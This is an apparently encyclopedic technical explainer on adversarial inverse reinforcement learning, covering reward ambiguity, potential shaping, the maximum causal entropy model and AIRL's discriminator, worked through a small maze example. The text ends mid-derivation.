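# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL): recovering rewards and policies from demonstrations

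## The problem of inferring a reward from demonstrations

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a machine-learning method that uses recordings of an agent carrying out a task to learn a policy, which is a rule for carrying out the task, and a reward function, which is a numerical account of what the agent was trying to achieve. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced it at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. AIRL is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000) described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

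In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, and an algorithm finds by trial and error a way of acting that collects as much of it as possible. Specifying the reward is often the hard part. Fu and colleagues give "socially acceptable" behaviour as an example of something difficult to specify, and note that a naive reward can produce unintended behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even pushing a peg into a hole takes a non-trivial reward function when the only input is camera images. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks what a person is optimising when riding a bicycle, a skill that many people can demonstrate but few could express as a formula.

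### A maze with a movable wall

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on a maze in which a point has to get past a wall to reach a goal. The wall leaves one opening, at its left end, and an experimenter can slide the wall so that the opening is at the right end instead. To define terms, we can reduce the maze to three places: the start (S), the space beyond the wall (B) and the goal (G).

Each place is a *state*. In every state the point has two *actions*, left and right. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each next state; in this maze they are all 0 or 1. When the opening is on the left, going left from S leads to B, and going right hits the wall and leaves the point at S. From B either action leads to G, and at G either action leaves the point where it is. Sliding the wall swaps the effects of left and right at S and changes nothing else.

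A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from the start onwards. The *reward function* in the example gives 1 for every step that begins at G and 0 for every other step. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point that goes left at once gets 0 on its first two steps and 1 on every step after that, so its return is 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. A point that bumps into the wall before going left arrives one step later, so its return is 7.29. An *optimal* policy is one with the highest expected return, which here means going left at S.

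A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of states and actions from someone who already performs the task well. The difficulty is that it does not include rewards, so they must be inferred from the recorded behavior.

### Copying the actions or recovering the reward

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, as one would train any classifier. The learner needs neither a reward nor any practice in the maze. However, one small error can carry it into a state the demonstrator never visited, where it has no action to copy and is likely to make another error.

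Changing the maze harms the clone more. The clone has learned "at S, go left", so once the experimenter slides the wall to block that path, it keeps pushing left against the wall indefinitely, even though it has seen S many times.

Inverse reinforcement learning first infers the reward, then finds a policy that maximises it. If the learner has inferred that the reward lies at G, it can practise in the altered maze and discover the opening on the right. Ng and Russell give two purposes for the field. One is to acquire skilled behaviour in this way. The other is to find out what reward a natural system is optimising, in which case the reward itself is the answer. Economists share this second aim. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the example of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and wants to know the utility function behind their choices.

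Inferring a reward takes more computation than copying the demonstrator directly, since the learner must usually solve a reinforcement learning problem, often many times. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods of this type had generally been less efficient than direct imitation. If the environment will never change and nobody needs to know the demonstrator's aims, copying may well be the better choice.

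### Why demonstrations leave the reward open

Inferring a reward from demonstrations is ambiguous in two ways. The first is that different policies can fit the same demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator went left at B in all three recordings, although the choice there makes no difference. A policy that always goes left at B fits the recordings, but so does one that tosses a coin there, since it would go left all three times with probability one in eight. More recordings reduce this ambiguity, and AIRL takes a principled way of choosing among the remaining policies from the maximum causal entropy model, which describes the demonstrator as balancing high reward against keeping its choices random.

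The other gap is between the policy and the reward, and no number of recordings closes it. Going left at S is optimal if the reward at G is 1, if it is 5, or if the reward is zero everywhere, because then every policy is optimal. Martin's lecture slides list constant rewards and multiples of a reward among the standard ambiguities. Another candidate is a reward of 1 for pressing left at S and nothing for anything else. The point can collect this reward only once, because pressing left carries it away from S, and discounting makes it best to collect it immediately. The behaviour in the original maze is the same, but this reward implies that the demonstrator wanted to press left at S, not to reach G.

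Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test of when such ambiguity matters. They group together all the rewards that would have produced the same data and ask whether every reward in the group would lead to the same result in the intended use. If so, the ambiguity is harmless. By that test, the left-pressing reward is good enough for someone who wants a policy for the original maze, but not for someone who plans to slide the wall or wants to know the demonstrator's purpose. Gleave and Toyer suggest avoiding the ambiguity of demonstrations by asking people to compare behaviours, which takes more effort from the user. Skalse and colleagues point out that comparisons can still leave some ambiguity, because two rewards can induce exactly the same preferences over trajectories.

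### Potential shaping

One family of equivalent rewards matters more to AIRL than all the others. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, came upon it from the practical side. Designers often add small bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*, and the bonuses can backfire: an agent that gets a bonus for each step towards the goal and pays nothing for each step back can profit by walking to and fro. Ng and colleagues found a form of bonus that is always safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to each state, and replace the reward r by

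r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where s' is the next state. The optimal policies stay the same, whatever the dynamics. Moreover, someone who knows nothing about the dynamics has no other additive bonus with this guarantee.

The maze shows why it works. Let Φ(S) = 2, Φ(B) = 9 and Φ(G) = 10, with γ = 0.9 as before. The step from S to B now pays 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 2 = 6.1. Bumping into the wall at S pays 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. The step from B to G pays 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and a step spent at the goal pays 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. So the shaped reward pays nothing at the goal, and anyone who read the demonstrator's purpose off these numbers would conclude that it cared about leaving S and was indifferent to G. The ranking of behaviours is nevertheless intact:

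| Behaviour in the original maze | Return under r | Return under r' | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at once | 8.1 | 6.1 | −2 |
| Into the wall once, then left | 7.29 | 5.29 | −2 |
| Into the wall for ever | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The difference is always −Φ(S). Each step along a trajectory adds the discounted potential of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts the same amount on leaving. The intermediate terms cancel, so over T steps the shaping terms sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. For example, the three-step trajectories S→B→G→G and S→S→B→G have returns of 0.81 and 0 under r, and 6.1 and 5.29 under r'. The shift in both cases is 0.729 × 10 − 2 = 5.29. On an endless trajectory, γᵀ shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the shift can't change which policy is best.

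In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare this with a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the path. With discounting, the comparison holds only for paths with the same number of steps. If the maze run ended on arrival at G, the shift would be 6.1 for an arrival after two steps and 5.29 after three, so the shaping would reward faster arrival whatever the original reward was. Skalse and colleagues therefore require the potential to be zero in terminal states.

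Jenner and colleagues also strengthen the negative half of the theorem. They prove that knowing certain transitions are impossible, such as a point jumping through a wall, does not make any further bonuses safe. The proof assumes that wherever a state has several possible successors, different actions can lead to them.

The theorem is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning because an observer cannot detect the shaping terms that a designer can safely add. Kang restates a result from econometrics that defines this ambiguity exactly for demonstrators who follow the entropy model. With the dynamics fixed, two rewards on states and actions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term, averaged over the possible next states. Such a demonstrator's mistakes can help an observer tell other rewards apart. With only 1 at stake for pressing left, it would bump into the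 wall more often than with a lasting reward at G, so enough demonstrations could rule out the simple left-pressing reward. No number of demonstrations could rule out the shaped reward in the table.

### When an action leads somewhere else

The guarantee of Ng and colleagues covers all dynamics, but a shaped reward carries over to the altered maze only if the shaping term is computed from the state the point actually enters. A learner that writes its reward as a function of state and action alone has to build in the next state that the old dynamics supplied. Its table for the original maze assigns 6.1 to left at S, −0.2 to right at S, and 0 everywhere else, which is entirely correct for that maze.

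After the wall moves, pressing left at S still gives a learned reward of 6.1, but the point now stays at S and can receive the same reward again. Pushing against the wall forever therefore gives a discounted return of 6.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 61, while going right through the new opening gives −0.2 and then nothing. The optimal policy under the learned reward stays at S, as the cloned policy did, and gets a ground-truth return of 0 when 8.1 was available.

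Fu and colleagues argue more generally that once an action leads to a different state, the old state-action reward is no longer a shaped version of the true one. Adding the next state as an input corrects the calculation, since 6.1 then belongs to the step from S to B, whichever action causes it. But this doesn't fully solve the learning problem, because the demonstrator could not have gone from S to B by pressing right, so the training data don't determine the reward for doing so. Fu and colleagues instead let the reward depend only on the current state, and they prove that this suffices under certain conditions on the dynamics.

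### Adversarial training

AIRL is called "adversarial" because it fits its reward using a method taken from *generative adversarial networks*, which were first used to produce artificial data such as images. Two models train in alternation. A *generator* turns random noise into samples, and a classifier, the *discriminator*, receives a mixture of real and generated samples and estimates the probability that each is real. The discriminator is trained to reduce its classification error and the generator to increase it. As Gleave and Toyer explain, the best possible discriminator for a fixed generator outputs D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of the sample x under the real and generated distributions. If the generator gives some kind of sample too little probability, D rises above 1/2 for those samples, which provides a signal the generator can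 learn from. Training can settle only when the two distributions are the same, at which point D is 1/2 for every sample and even the best discriminator does no better than chance.

In AIRL, the learned policy acts as the generator and the demonstrator's transitions serve as the real data. At equilibrium, the policy matches the demonstrator's, so an ordinary discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and is useless as a reward. This is why Fu and colleagues say that generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method based on the same principle, recovers a policy but not a reward. AIRL gives the discriminator an internal structure from which a reward can still be recovered when its output is constant.

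### What the evidence must show

Fu and colleagues claim that one training run produces both a policy about as good as one from direct imitation and a reward that can be used to train a new policy under different dynamics. They also claim that the method recovers the ground-truth reward up to a constant in small problems. The claim about the policy is easy to check in simulation, where the experimenter knows the ground-truth reward and can measure how much of it the policy collects. A good score is almost no evidence about the learned reward, since the table that assigns 6.1 to pressing left would also get a perfect score.

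Testing a learned reward requires changing the environment's dynamics. The experimenter trains a new policy in the altered environment using only the learned reward, then scores it by the ground-truth reward. Ideally, the experimenter also compares it with a policy trained on the ground-truth reward and with the original policy, transferred unchanged. Success in one altered maze is evidence only about that alteration, so a claim about all dynamics needs a proof, which rests on assumptions. Kang lists four for AIRL: a reward that depends only on the state, deterministic dynamics, sufficient overlap in which states can follow which, and training that reaches its equilibrium. He argues that the ambiguity returns if any of these fails, so it matters how closely the experimental tasks meet them. Records of human choices include no ground-truth reward, so a reward learned from them can be tested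 only indirectly, for instance by whether it predicts what people do after their circumstances change.

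## The maximum causal entropy model of the demonstrator

A method that learns a reward from demonstrations needs a rule for how probable each demonstration is under a given reward. Strict optimality is a poor rule. An optimal demonstrator never bumps into the maze wall, so a single recorded bump would rule out every reward that makes it worth leaving S at once. Fu and colleagues instead use the maximum causal entropy model, which Ziebart (2010) developed in his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, and which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) described more briefly in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Under this model, the demonstrator usually takes the better action but sometimes takes a worse one, less often the more it would lose.

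### Matching features with the least commitment

The model starts from *features*, quantities that an observer can add up along a trajectory. One feature in the maze is the discounted number of steps that begin at G. For a point that goes left at once, this feature totals 8.1. Suppose our demonstrator instead hits the wall on 23% of its attempts to leave S, so its recordings average 7.86.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, an imitator that matches the demonstrator's expected features also earns the same expected reward, even if it doesn't know the weights. But matching features doesn't determine the policy. As Ziebart and colleagues point out, usually no optimal policy reproduces the features of imperfect demonstrations, while many stochastic policies do. In the maze, matching the feature doesn't determine the choice at B, and neither did the recordings.

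Ziebart and colleagues choose among these policies with the principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957: of all the distributions that fit the known facts, take the one that commits itself to the least beyond them. Entropy measures this lack of commitment. For a single choice it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the option taken, which gives 0 for a certainty and log 2 ≈ 0.693 for a fair coin (all logarithms here are natural). *Causal entropy* adds up the entropy of the agent's choices along a trajectory, each conditioned only on what the agent knows when it acts:

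H(π) = E_π[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

The principle of maximum causal entropy is to choose the policy with the greatest H(π) among those that match the demonstrator's expected features. At B, this means choosing the coin toss, since the feature is the same whichever way the point goes.

The maximum causal entropy policy can also be justified as a way to predict the demonstrator's actions. Suppose a forecaster who knows the dynamics gives each action the demonstrator takes a probability p and loses −log p, while an adversary may pick the demonstrator's policy from all those with the observed features. Ziebart and colleagues prove that predicting with the maximum causal entropy policy minimizes the forecaster's worst possible loss.

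### How the multipliers become rewards

Nothing in the principle mentions a reward. One appears when we solve the constrained problem by Lagrange's method, which replaces each constraint with a weighted penalty. Let φ(s, a) be the vector of features and θ a vector with one weight, or *multiplier*, for each. The Lagrangian is

Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ · ( E_π[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_D[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] ),

where E_D is the average over the demonstrations. The method finds the policy that maximises Λ for a fixed θ, then moves θ so as to lower that maximum, and repeats the two steps until the features match.

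While θ is fixed, the demonstrations contribute only a constant. The policy therefore has to maximise

E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ ( θ · φ(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ],

which is an ordinary reinforcement learning objective with reward θ · φ(s, a) and a bonus for randomness. This is why Gleave and Toyer read the multipliers as the weights of a reward function. For the demonstrations that average 7.86, the multiplier on steps at G comes out at 1, the value of the ground-truth reward in the maze.

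Ziebart and colleagues state that the argument requires some policy to be able to achieve the required features and the solution to give every action a positive probability. A demonstrator that never touches the wall violates the second condition, because only a policy that never goes right at S averages 8.1, and no finite multiplier produces such a policy.

### The soft Bellman equations

We still need the policy that maximises reward plus entropy for a given reward. Let V(s) be the largest expected total of the two, discounted, that an agent can collect from state s onwards. Let Q(s, a) be what it collects if it takes action a first, leaving out the entropy of that first choice:

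Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s')].

At s the agent chooses probabilities π(a|s) that maximise Σₐ π(a|s)Q(s, a) − Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Setting the derivative to zero gives Q(s, a) − log π(a|s) − 1 − η = 0, where the multiplier η keeps the probabilities summing to 1. So log π(a|s) equals Q(s, a) minus an amount that is the same for every action, which makes π(a|s) proportional to exp Q(s, a). Putting this back into the objective gives the maximum itself:

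V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ).

These are the *soft Bellman equations*. Replacing the log-sum-exp with an ordinary maximum gives the standard equations for an optimal policy. If the task has a last step, one can solve them backwards from there. For tasks with no last step, Kang proves that applying the soft equations repeatedly to any bounded starting guess converges to a unique solution, and that each pass multiplies the error by at most γ.

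The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the *soft advantage* of the action. Taking logarithms of the last equation gives

log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

so an observer who knew the demonstrator's exact action probabilities would know its soft advantages too. AIRL depends on this identity, because what its discriminator can recover from demonstrations is the logarithm of an action probability.

Consider a state with two actions whose Q values are 1 and 0. Then V = log(e + 1) ≈ 1.313, the action probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, and the soft advantages are −0.313 and −1.313. Both advantages are negative because they are logarithms of probabilities below 1. V exceeds the larger Q value because it adds the entropy of the choice, 0.582, to the expected Q value, 0.731.

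Solving the equations for the original maze, again with γ = 0.9, shows what this model lets us learn from the demonstrator's mistakes. The rewards below are the candidates that were indistinguishable under strict optimality.

| Reward | Probability of going left at S | Probability of hitting the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step at G | 0.768 | 0.232 |
| 5 for each step at G | 0.991 | 0.009 |
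| 1 for pressing left at S | 0.544 | 0.456 |
| 0 everywhere | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 for each step at G, with potential shaping | 0.768 | 0.232 |

With enough recordings, the frequency of bumps alone would distinguish the first four rewards. The recordings cannot reveal the shaped reward, because shaping changes Q(s, a) and V(s) by the same amount, −Φ(s), so every soft advantage stays the same, as Gleave and Toyer prove.

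The difference between the first two rows should be interpreted with caution. The entropy bonus has a weight, often called the *temperature*, which is 1 in the equations above. Doubling both the temperature and the reward leaves the policy unchanged. A demonstrator who rarely makes mistakes may therefore have a lot at stake or may simply be careful, but with the temperature fixed at 1, both cases appear in the model as high stakes.

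### Why the entropy must be causal

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) had already modelled navigation and driving by maximising the entropy of whole trajectories. A trajectory includes chance events as well as choices, so its entropy is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. A policy can raise the transition entropy by seeking out uncertain outcomes.

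In a state with two actions of equal expected reward, one action might lead to a known state and the other to one of two states, chosen by a fair coin toss. Whole-trajectory entropy is greatest when each of the three possible trajectories has probability 1/3, so an agent that maximizes it takes the gamble two-thirds of the time. Maximizing it effectively adds log 2, the entropy of the coin toss, to the value of the gamble, which changes the odds of gambling from even to 2 to 1. A biased coin would add less. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's own choice, so maximizing it makes the two actions equally likely.

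The error carries over into the inferred reward. If a demonstrator took the two actions equally often, an observer using whole-trajectory entropy would expect more gambling if the rewards were equal, and so would conclude that the demonstrator valued the gamble at log 2 less than the sure thing.

Another candidate, the entropy of the actions given the complete sequence of states, can instead understate the agent's randomness. In the same example, the next state reveals which action the agent took, so the actions have zero entropy given the states, even if the agent chose by tossing its own coin. Ziebart and colleagues stress that an agent in an uncertain environment does not know future states when it acts, so the probabilities of its actions must not be conditioned on those states.

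A related mistake arises from a convenient formula. When the dynamics are deterministic, the model gives each possible trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. It is tempting to extend this to uncertain environments by multiplying in the transition probabilities:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) exp( γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ).

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an example they simplified from Ziebart's thesis. A long, safe path leads to a state worth 1. A shortcut reaches the same state half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100, so it is worth about −50 on average. No real policy could improve these odds, but the formula treats the lucky outcome as one the agent can choose, with log 2 ≈ 0.69 subtracted from its return. If the agent discounts the safe path's delayed reward heavily enough, the formula favours the shortcut.

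Fu and colleagues cite the causal model as their framework but write the likelihood of a trajectory in this second form. The difference doesn't matter in the maze, where every transition is certain. In an environment with random transitions, however, AIRL's derivation does not describe the demonstrator that the causal model assumes.

### The likelihood gradient

Maximum likelihood leads to the same reward weights without any mention of matching features. It looks for the reward r_θ under which the demonstrations are most probable. By the identity above, the log-probability of each demonstrated action is

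log π(aₜ|sₜ) = r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) + γE[V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(sₜ).

When we discount these terms and add them along a trajectory, the values cancel in the same way that the potentials did in shaping. The average over the demonstrations is

L(θ) = E_D[ Σₜ γᵗ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E[V(s₀)] + constant,

where the constant collects the probabilities of the starting state and the transitions, which do not depend on θ. The cancellation requires the demonstrated transitions to follow the dynamics on average, which Gleave and Toyer consider a reasonable approximation for a large set of demonstrations.

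The first term favours a high reward for what the demonstrator did. The second penalises a reward that is high for everything, since that would also raise the value of the starting state. Differentiating V(s₀) gives the expected sum of reward gradients under the model's own policy π_θ, so

∇L(θ) = E_D[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_π_θ[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Each update raises the reward where the demonstrator goes more often than the model predicts and lowers it where the demonstrator goes less often. For a reward that is linear in features, ∇r_θ is φ, and the update is zero exactly when the model's expected features match the demonstrator's. A neural network can replace the linear reward without changing the formula, but the maximum-entropy justification no longer holds, although Gleave and Toyer report that the method still appears to work well in practice.

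Suppose the only unknown in the maze is the reward θ for a step at G, and the demonstrator always goes left at once. The demonstrator's discounted count of steps at G is 8.1. With θ = 1 the model's policy averages 7.86, so the gradient is 0.24 and θ rises. With θ = 5 the model's policy averages 8.09, and the gradient is about 0.008, still positive. The gradient never reaches zero, so θ grows without limit. Flawless demonstrations imply that G is worth reaching but put no upper bound on θ. Ziebart and colleagues suggest regularising the weights to allow for features estimated from small samples, and a penalty on large weights would also stop this growth.

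The first term of the gradient requires only an average over the recorded demonstrations. The second is much harder to compute because it averages over the behaviour of a policy that has not yet been computed. If the dynamics are known and there are few states, the algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues works backwards through the soft Bellman equations to compute the policy, then forwards to compute how often that policy visits each state. It must repeat both passes whenever θ changes.

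A robot usually has no table of transition probabilities, so it can't do either pass. It can sample trajectories only by acting, and to sample from π_θ it must first learn π_θ by reinforcement learning. Gleave and Toyer say this takes an extreme amount of computation, because the learning would have to run again after every update to the reward. One alternative is *importance sampling*, which takes trajectories from another policy and gives more weight to those that π_θ would produce more often than that policy does. The estimate becomes noisy if the other policy rarely does what π_θ would do, since a few trajectories then carry nearly all the weight. Guided cost learning, a forerunner of AIRL, therefore improves the sampling policy by a few steps of reinforcement learning after each change to the reward. AIRL also alternates between updating the reward and improving the policy, but it approximates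 the gradient by training a classifier.

### The same model in economics

Economists arrived at the same equations about twenty years earlier. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace them to Rust's 1987 work, which extended Daniel McFadden's theory of single choices to sequences of choices. In each period of a *dynamic discrete choice* model, every action a carries an extra gain or loss ε(a), called a *shock*, which the person can see and the observer cannot. For example, a worker choosing between jobs might know that one of the offices is pleasant. The person always takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), but the choice looks random to the observer.

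The two models coincide when the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which has a skewed bell shape with a longer tail towards high values. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same spread, centred on different Q values, is also a Gumbel variable, centred on log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), which is the formula for V(s). The probability that action a has the largest value is exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q, which is the soft-optimal policy. Kang proves that with shocks of unit scale and mean zero, and a weight of 1 on entropy, the same reward leads to the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of data. Recorded states and actions therefore cannot show which model is true, however many are collected.

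In the economists' model, the entropy term that machine learning treats as a bonus for randomising is the expected value of the chosen action's shock, which the observer doesn't see. In the earlier state with Q values of 1 and 0, the shock averages 0.313 when the person picks the first action and 1.313 when the person picks the second. These are the soft advantages with their signs reversed, so the Q value plus the shock averages 1.313, which is V, whichever action the person picks. The average shock over both cases, weighted by how often the person picks each action, is 0.582, the entropy of the choice.

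The choice between these readings affects how one should use the learned reward. Gleave and Toyer treat departures from the best action as random mistakes. If they are right, a policy that maximises r without the entropy bonus will serve the demonstrator's aims better than the demonstrator did. If the departures were instead responses to real advantages that the observer missed, that policy loses those advantages. Rawat and Rust prefer the second reading for people, since they see no clear reason why anyone should care about the entropy of a policy. They mention an alternative in which entropy represents the cost of acquiring information about the options, but note that it covers only one-shot choices. The first reading seems more natural for a robot that copies a skilled operator's movements, since much of the variation is plausibly slips of the hand.

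### What the model assumes about people

Under the model, the odds of taking one action over another are the exponential of the difference between their Q values. An action with a Q value 1 below that of the best action is about 2.7 times less likely to be taken, and one with a Q value 5 below is about 148 times less likely. Since every action has a nonzero probability, the model doesn't rule out any physically possible set of demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer regard this as important for modelling humans, who often depart from optimal behaviour in complex tasks.

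Ziebart and colleagues tested this tolerance in a helicopter simulator. They generated five training trajectories of 100 time steps each by adding noise to the actions of a controller that was optimal for hovering, then learned a cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) from them. An earlier method, maximum margin planning, performed poorly because no cost function makes the noisy flights optimal. Measured by the true cost, the controller that was optimal for the maximum causal entropy cost did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. This is good evidence that the model tolerates random error. However, adding noise to an optimal controller is close to what the model assumes, and a human pilot's errors might be quite different.

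The model also assumes that the demonstrator accounts for its own future errors when it plans. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, Rawat and Rust describe the demonstrator as computing Q as if it would act perfectly from the next step on, even though it will still make errors. With a reward of 1 at G, this demonstrator would go left at S with probability 0.69, compared with 0.77 in the causal entropy model. Most of the difference arises because the causal entropy demonstrator values staying at S less, since it expects to bump into the wall again. The same recordings can therefore yield different rewards, depending on how much foresight the observer attributes to the demonstrator.

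The model also treats the demonstrator's errors as independent from one step to the next, given the state. Rawat and Rust call the corresponding assumption about shocks in economic models restrictive, and say that economists adopt it for computational reasons. Suppose a driver avoids a bridge all week because of a worry the data don't record. The model treats each detour as separate evidence about the route, and will attribute the detours to a stable dislike of the bridge.

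Another assumption lies in how the observer lists the actions. If we split the second action in our two-action state into two that do the same thing, the Q values become 1, 0 and 0, and the probability of the best action falls from 0.731 to 0.576. The demonstrator's situation hasn't changed, but the formula gives each copy the same weight as the original action had.

The model's most serious omission is systematic error. It assumes that the demonstrator knows the dynamics, which Rawat and Rust, using the economists' term *rational expectations*, describe as a strong assumption. Suppose someone in the original maze wants to reach G but firmly believes that the opening is on the right, and so pushes right repeatedly. Under the model, errors that lose a lot of reward should be rare, so the frequent pushing cannot count as an error, and the best-fitting reward will make staying at S attractive.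 More recordings of the same person will make that conclusion look more certain. The model has the same difficulty with demonstrators who are consistently poor at a task, and some later methods deal with them by treating AIRL's reward as only a first estimate.

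## How the discriminator is built and trained

Training a policy against a classifier requires only samples of the demonstrator's and the policy's behaviour, but recovering a reward from that training also requires the classifier to have a particular formula. AIRL's formula developed from an imitation method whose classifier had no set formula and a theoretical proposal that applied one to whole trajectories.

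### Imitation with an unstructured classifier

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need to learn a reward when the only goal is imitation. They proved that if inverse reinforcement learning places no restriction on the reward, reinforcement learning on the recovered reward produces a policy that visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the demonstrator does, and that the reward is only a Lagrange multiplier enforcing this match. Their method, GAIL, therefore tries to match the frequencies directly.

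GAIL's discriminator is an ordinary neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a probability D. Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that the pair came from the learner, so the policy minimises log D. AIRL uses the opposite convention. On the harder of nine simulated control tasks, GAIL's policies almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance.

Because D ends at 1/2 for every pair, GAIL's users keep the policy and throw the discriminator away.

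### Filling in the policy's probability

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, noticed that an ordinary discriminator does unnecessary work. It has to learn from samples how probable each trajectory τ is under both the demonstrator and the policy, even though the policy can report how probable its own actions were. Finn and colleagues put the known probability into the formula and leave only the demonstrator's part to the network:

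D(τ) = exp f(τ) / ( exp f(τ) + π(τ) ).

Here f(τ) is the learned score of the trajectory and π(τ) is the product of the policy's action probabilities along it. The environment's transition probabilities cancel because they would multiply every term. In the original notation, f is a negative cost minus log Z, where Z is a learned constant that makes the modelled probabilities sum to 1. The discriminator is an ordinary classifier except that it subtracts log π(τ) from the network's output before converting it to a probability.

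This discriminator is optimal when exp f(τ) equals the demonstrator's probability of the trajectory, regardless of the current policy. The score f(τ) therefore remains informative when the policy matches the demonstrator. Finn and colleagues suggest that this independence from the policy could also make training more stable.

They also prove that training this classifier is equivalent to guided cost learning, which estimates the likelihood gradient by importance sampling. The Z that minimises the classification loss is the importance-sampling estimate of the normalising constant. With that Z, the classification loss has the same derivative with respect to the reward parameters as the likelihood objective, provided the importance weights stay fixed during differentiation. The policy's loss is its expected cost minus its entropy, plus a constant.

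If the policy's probabilities are available, one could fit them to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning. Finn and colleagues argue that adversarial training still helps when the policy is too simple to reproduce everything in the data. Suppose half the demonstrations steer left around a tree and half steer right, and the policy can produce only one steering angle plus some noise. Maximum likelihood has to give both sides some probability, so it centres the policy on the tree. Adversarial training penalises trajectories the demonstrator would not produce, which favours a policy that picks one side and misses the tree, though it no longer reproduces both routes.

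### From trajectories to single steps

Finn and colleagues published a derivation but no experiments. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, they found that a discriminator trained on trajectories overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor learning signal.

The log-odds of a trajectory are the sum of f − log π over its steps, so their spread grows with length. If each term varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the sum over 100 steps has a standard deviation of 3. A trajectory one standard deviation above the average then has about 20 times the odds of an average one, and a few such trajectories dominate the estimate. The classifier also has few training examples, because fifty demonstrations of 100 steps contain 5,000 transitions but only 50 trajectories.

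AIRL applies the formula to one step at a time:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a|s) ).

Kang cautions that this doesn't follow from the trajectory formula by ordinary probability. AIRL takes one term of the sum and treats it as a classifier in its own right, whereas an exact classifier for single steps would have to account for all the histories that could lead to the step. We can see what this changes by solving for the best f. Let d_E(s) and d_π(s) be the shares of time that the demonstrator and the policy spend in state s, and let π_E be the demonstrator's policy. The ideal classifier's log-odds are

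log[ d_E(s) π_E(a|s) ] − log[ d_π(s) π(a|s) ],

and AIRL's are f(s, a) − log π(a|s). Equating them gives

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log( d_E(s) / d_π(s) ).

Moving from whole trajectories to single steps reduces the noise, but it makes the best f depend on the current policy through the states that policy visits. The best f in the trajectory version does not depend on the policy.

In the maze, the soft-optimal demonstrator goes left at S with probability 0.768. If the policy still goes left there with probability 0.5, and a visit after t steps is weighted by γᵗ with γ = 0.9, the policy's weighted visits to S total 1.82 and the demonstrator's total 1.26. The extra term at S is therefore log(1.26/1.82) = −0.36. At B and G it is 0.07. These terms are zero when the policy matches the demonstrator.

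When the learned policy matches the demonstrator's, D is 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL, but in AIRL this implies exp f(s, a) = π_E(a|s). So f equals log π_E, which is the demonstrator's soft advantage. Kang notes that this conclusion assumes that training has reached the demonstrator's policy and that the network can represent the best discriminator. Even then, it holds only for the states the demonstrator visits. He also points out that log π_E is just the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities, which one could estimate without adversarial training. Anything AIRL adds for someone who wants a reward must therefore come from splitting log π_E into a reward and a correction.

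### The policy's training signal

The policy trains on the discriminator's log-odds. Since D / (1 − D) = exp f / π,

log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

Its expected discounted sum is

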